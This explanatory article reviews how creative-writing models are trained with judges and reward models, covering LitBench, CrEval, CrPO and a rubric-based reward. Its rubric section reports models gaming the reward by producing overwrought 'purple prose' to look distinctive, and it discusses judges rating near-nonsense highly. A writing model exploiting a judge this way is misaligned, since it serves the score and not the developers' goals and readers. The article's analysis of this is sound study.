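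One fix is to divide the originality and quality scores by their own standard deviations before adding them. This works if the small differences in scores are real, but it also magnifies noise. If 97 of 100 answers get a 5 for originality and three get a 4, those three are each 5.7 standard deviations below the average. They would receive a large penalty for losing a single point, even though they might not lose it if the judge scored them again. Before giving small differences more weight, a developer should check that they persist when the prompt changes and that they agree with people's ratings.

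Even with a perfect judge, the developer has to decide how much weight to give originality. If the judge scores the academy story 5 for quality and 2 for originality, and the lost-property story the reverse, both average 3.5, which is a legitimate result of equal weights. But if the judge compresses the originality scores to, say, 4.7 and 5.0, the academy story averages 4.85 and the lost-property story still averages 3.5. Training then strongly favors the derivative story, although the developer never chose that.

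### What a preference label leaves out

Developers can avoid choosing weights by collecting preferences and training a reward model to predict which text people prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) did this for stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. Its dataset has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Each pair contains two stories written for the same premise, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

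Raw upvotes are a poor guide, so Fein and colleagues filtered the story pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't win by having been online longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner. A small reward model trained without that last step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

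| Judge or reward model | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Reward model that scores each story (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Reward model that picks the winner | 78% |
| Reward model that reasons before picking | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Training on the task raised models of the same small size from about 58% to 78%. The prompted judges are old, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

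The advantage was much smaller on model-written stories, which a reward model has to judge during training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 premises, ranked them with the reward model, and asked 46 people to compare the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. People chose the highest-ranked story only 56% of the time. A 2025 preprint of the paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. The reward model may transfer poorly to model-written text, or the stories may have differed too little for people to have a clear preference.

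The reward model also did badly on comparisons of the New Yorker and model-written stories from *Art or Artifice?*, getting 68 of 144 right, slightly below chance. Reddit readers and literary experts evidently value different things.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and noticed that the pieces with more upvotes often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while the losers felt dry. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish the losers. This suggests that upvotes partly reflect originality, perhaps more than they reflect polish. But the sample is small, and a twist can also be a cliché.

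Some recognizable features also helped predict which story in a pair won. Stories with detailed inner thoughts and stories that refer to themselves as stories tended to win, while those with first-person narration or long passages of invented history tended to lose. A simple model using only such features agreed with upvotes on 61% of pairs, so most of what the better reward models learned remains unexplained.

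Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes can reflect humor, the time of posting, social dynamics and the writer's reputation, and that the labels reduce creative quality to "a single axis of comparison". In the preprint, they add that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-class.

The single axis is a problem even if every upvote reflects the text alone. Suppose a reader prefers the story with the higher a×Q + b×O, where a and b are the weights the reader gives quality (Q) and originality (O). The academy story leads the lost-property story by 3 points on quality and trails by 3 on originality, so its win implies that a is greater than b. But a story that is both better written and more original wins with any positive weights, so it is impossible to tell from the label which dimension decided the outcome.

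If originality and quality correlate at 0.5, they favor different stories in about a third of pairs. At 0.8, this happens in only a fifth. Those are the pairs that could teach a reward model the difference, but nobody can find them without separate scores for each story. The standard training loss doesn't look for them either:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here r is the reward model's single score for a story, and σ turns the difference between two stories' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Any r that scores winners above losers lowers the loss, whether it tracks originality, craft or something correlated with them.

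Adding more criteria to the labelling prompt doesn't separate originality from quality if the judge still picks a single winner. Some of the prompts that Fein and colleagues tried on their judges listed originality next to imagery, coherence and technical skill, then asked for one preferred story. Cao, Liu and colleagues had separate judgments for their 87 attributes, so they could estimate the weights afterward, but the weights can't be estimated this way from a dataset that records only winners.

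### Training with a dedicated creativity evaluator

One alternative is to train a judge only to decide which text is more creative. *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, CrEval, trained mostly on Chinese texts ranging from jokes to classical poetry. Given a prompt and two responses, it decides which response is more creative, or that they are about equal.

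People find this question easier when they can see the prompt. Three annotators who compared 400 pairs of texts agreed moderately without the prompt (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) and well with it (0.75). For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" is an odd phrase alone, but a funny answer when the prompt asks what else wakes you up besides an alarm.

Thirty annotators then rated the test responses for creativity, producing more than 3,000 test pairs. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators and its kappa.

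| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| CrEval, 14B | 76.2% | 0.61 |
| CrEval, 7B | 74.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 74.0% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, the model behind CrEval 14B | 66.1% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.2% | 0.52 |
| Perplexity alone | 43.0% | −0.04 |

CrEval improved a good deal on the model it started from, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model with an ordinary prompt, nearly matched it. CrEval's main benefit may be that it is small and needs little enough compute to run many times during training.

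CrEval separates creativity from general preference better than it separates originality from quality. Cao, Wang and colleagues define creative work as new, surprising and valuable, so CrEval is meant to reward value as well as originality. Its training labels also mix the two. With over a million responses, people couldn't label every pair, so the researchers assumed that a stronger model's response is more creative than a weaker model's. Annotators agreed with this in 86.6% of sampled cases. But stronger models also write more fluently and follow instructions better, and a judge could learn to recognize those qualities instead of creativity. The researchers also used responses to unrelated prompts as examples of the least creative answer, which trains the judge to reward relevance. Few people would call an irrelevant answer creative, but it may still be very original.

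The CrEval paper tested CrEval in training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred response was always the original one from the dataset, and the methods differed in how they chose the rejected one. Annotators then compared the trained models' answers with answers from GPT-4o-mini.

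| How the developer trained Qwen2.5-7B | Wins over GPT-4o-mini, people | Wins over GPT-4o-mini, CrEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses, no pairs | 35.8% | 40.3% |
| DPO, rejected response picked at random | 52.2% | 61.4% |
| DPO, rejected response is one CrEval ranked lowest | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| DPO, 70% ranked lowest and 30% ranked highest | 58.8% | 68.8% |

Selecting with CrEval instead of at random raised the win rate in human judgments by 6.7 points. The human percentages for the three DPO methods are consistent with 600 judgments each. If those judgments were independent, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors and probably real, but it is less certain if several annotators judged the same answers. CrEval's win rates for the models trained with it were about 10 points higher than people's, so a developer who used CrEval for both training and evaluation would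 overestimate the models' success against GPT-4o-mini.

The experiment shows that a creativity judge can help make answers that people find more creative. It doesn't show whether the gain came from originality or better execution, because the annotators judged only creativity.

### Weighting novelty and quality separately

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, came closer to an experiment with and without a separate originality signal. They started with people's creativity ratings of responses to more than 30 psychological tests and turned the English ones into 42,058 preference pairs. Their method, CrPO, then gives each pair a weight in DPO:

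weight = λd × diversity + λn × novelty + λs × surprise + λq × quality

Each term describes the preferred response on a scale from 0 to 1, and the λ values are switches that the developer sets. Quality comes from an existing reward model. Surprise is the response's perplexity, diversity is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to that prompt, and novelty compares the range of meaning in its words with the range in those other responses. The weight determines how much the pair counts, whereas a judge's reward determines which response wins.

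The merging can happen even here. In an invented example, the winner of one pair has novelty 0.9 and quality 0.2, and the winner of another has novelty 0.2 and quality 0.9. With only the novelty term on, the pairs have weights of 0.9 and 0.2, so the novel winner counts 4.5 times as much. With both the novelty and quality terms on, each pair has a weight of 1.1, so the two winners count equally.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with different terms in the training objective. Each version with a single term scored highest on the matching measure. Adding a quality term to a novelty, diversity or surprise term raised quality but lowered the score on the original target. This is the clearest experimental evidence that combining separate signals during training can reduce originality, at least as these measures define it.

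Several things limit what it shows about judges:

- The novelty score came from a formula, and the same formula then measured the improvement. It also uses an absolute difference, so a response whose words range unusually *narrowly* in meaning counts as novel too.
- The reward model that measured quality in the main evaluation had learned from the same creativity ratings as the writing models. A high "quality" score therefore partly means that people would call the response creative, which makes the reported lack of a quality cost less reassuring.
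- People made only 320 comparisons, spread evenly over five versions of CrPO and four baselines. That is about 16 per matchup, too few to rank the versions.

The raters in those comparisons judged overall creativity, and the version with novelty, diversity and surprise did better than the version that also had quality. That agrees with the automatic scores, but with 16 comparisons per matchup, the difference could easily be due to chance.

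Training on the creativity pairs with ordinary DPO, without extra terms, was enough to outperform commercial models such as GPT-4o on the automatic creativity measures. Preference training therefore doesn't have to reduce originality, and whether it does depends on what the people or judges who supplied the preferences rewarded.

### A rubric as the reward

According to Rajendhran and colleagues, recent training runs for creative writing mostly use reward models that return a single score or preference. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for storytelling that writes out its reasoning. The reasoning could show why a story was preferred, which a score or preference alone doesn't, but adding reasoning lowered accuracy in LitBench.

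Rajendhran and colleagues used a judge with a detailed rubric instead. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,400 prompts they had derived from published short stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric has six positive dimensions, such as voice and character depth, worth up to 100 points in total, and ten penalties worth up to 151, plus a small bonus and a small extra penalty for anything else. The judge scores each dimension, and the reward adds them up:

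score = positives − penalties + bonus − extra penalty

No dimension is called originality, and the closest is a penalty for predictable plots and clichés. Generic language has its own penalty. If the ten penalties had equal maximums, predictability could lower a story's score by about 15 points on a scale from −159 to 108, about 6% of the range. Its actual influence would depend on how much the penalty varied among the six stories in each training group, as in the arithmetic above.

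Two annotators compared stories and other texts for 60 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained model's texts to the original model's 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 55% to 80%). The trained model roughly tied with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. Rajendhran and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.4, for their main evaluation. Under that judge, the model's average rubric score rose from 18.5 to 52.1 after training, compared with 68.7 for the human-written stories.

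The rubric rewarded distinctive style, and models trained toward its positive dimensions learned an easy way to appear distinctive. They produced "systematically purple prose", so Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language. The final model's prose was still overwrought to some extent. Annotators liked its voice and ambition but found some of the writing heavy with jargon and one story's wordplay too "try hard".

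A reward for originality could fail because unusual wording is easier to produce than an unusual idea, and a judge that confuses the two will reward the wording. Scoring originality and quality separately doesn't prevent this unless the originality score ignores style.

Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test each part of their rubric. They compared training with and without human-written stories in the groups (52.1 and 49.7 on the rubric, respectively), but not with and without the predictability penalty.

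### Does AI feedback make writing more alike?

Christoph Heilig found in an experiment that OpenAI's models gave higher literary scores to near-nonsense, and he has conjectured that OpenAI tuned GPT-5 to score well with model judges. If judges give high scores to atmospheric abstractions, a model trained on those scores would learn to produce them, and the judges would keep scoring them highly.

His rating experiment fits the conjecture but doesn't test it. Even if no judge was used in GPT-5's training, GPT-5 could write such prose and the judges could rate it highly because they all learned from similar text and similar human preferences. The purple prose in Rajendhran and colleagues' early models is better evidence for the mechanism, since their reward is known to have come from a judge, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did. Testing the conjecture directly would require details of GPT-5's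 training rewards, or two versions of a model that differ only in whether a person or a judge supplied the preferences.

Others go further and predict a feedback loop in which judges prefer polished, model-like text, developers train writing models on those preferences, the models' text spreads online, and the next judges learn from it. Each link is plausible, and some have been measured. Judges often score model-written text above human text when people don't, and training on a judge's reward can change style. But none of the training studies above followed several generations of models, so the full loop is still a prediction. The effect might also shrink with each round if developers keep adding new human writing or human ratings.

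It's also unclear how much of the sameness comes from AI feedback in particular. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues cite several studies that link preference training, including training on human preferences, to less diverse answers. In their own tests, chat models such as GPT-4o tended to score high on quality but low on novelty, diversity and surprise. Those tests compared finished models, which differ in far more than the feedback used to train them.

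Originality and sameness also need different measurements. A judge that scores one story at a time has no access to the model's other stories. If the lost-property story gets a 5 for originality and the model learns to write it for every prompt that allows it, each copy would still deserve a 5 compared with what people have written. The average originality score would be perfect even though the model kept writing the same story, so a high score during training is no evidence against homogenization. To reward variety, a developer has to compare answers with one another, as the diversity term in CrPO does.

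### An experiment that would isolate the originality score

None of these studies trained the same model with and without a judge's separate originality score. CrPO varied a novelty term, but calculated it with a formula instead of using a judge. The CrEval study used a judge of overall creativity and varied how rejected answers were picked. Rajendhran and colleagues varied the use of human stories.

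The missing experiment would train copies of one model under three rewards:

- **Quality only.** The judge scores each story for quality.
- **Quality and originality.** The judge scores the two in separate calls, and the developer gives them equal influence by adjusting for their spread within each group of stories.
- **Quality and shuffled originality.** The developer uses the same scores but assigns the originality scores to stories in the group at random.

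The shuffled version serves as a control, because adding any varying number to the reward changes the training, if only by making it noisier. If the model trained on real originality scores writes stories that are no more original than those of the model trained on shuffled scores, the judge's originality score contained nothing useful for training.

People would then rate the stories for originality and quality without knowing which model wrote each one, and the researchers would measure how similar each model's stories are to one another. If people's quality ratings rose but their originality ratings didn't, the judge's originality score would have been measuring quality. If the originality ratings and the similarity between stories both rose, the model would have learned a few unusual ideas and repeated them.

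Rajendhran and colleagues trained each of their models only once, for just under $500 per model, including about $60 for the judge. Repetition matters here because a difference between two single runs could be luck. At that price, training five models with each of three rewards would cost around $7,500, which isn't expensive by the standards of the field. The human ratings would probably cost more.
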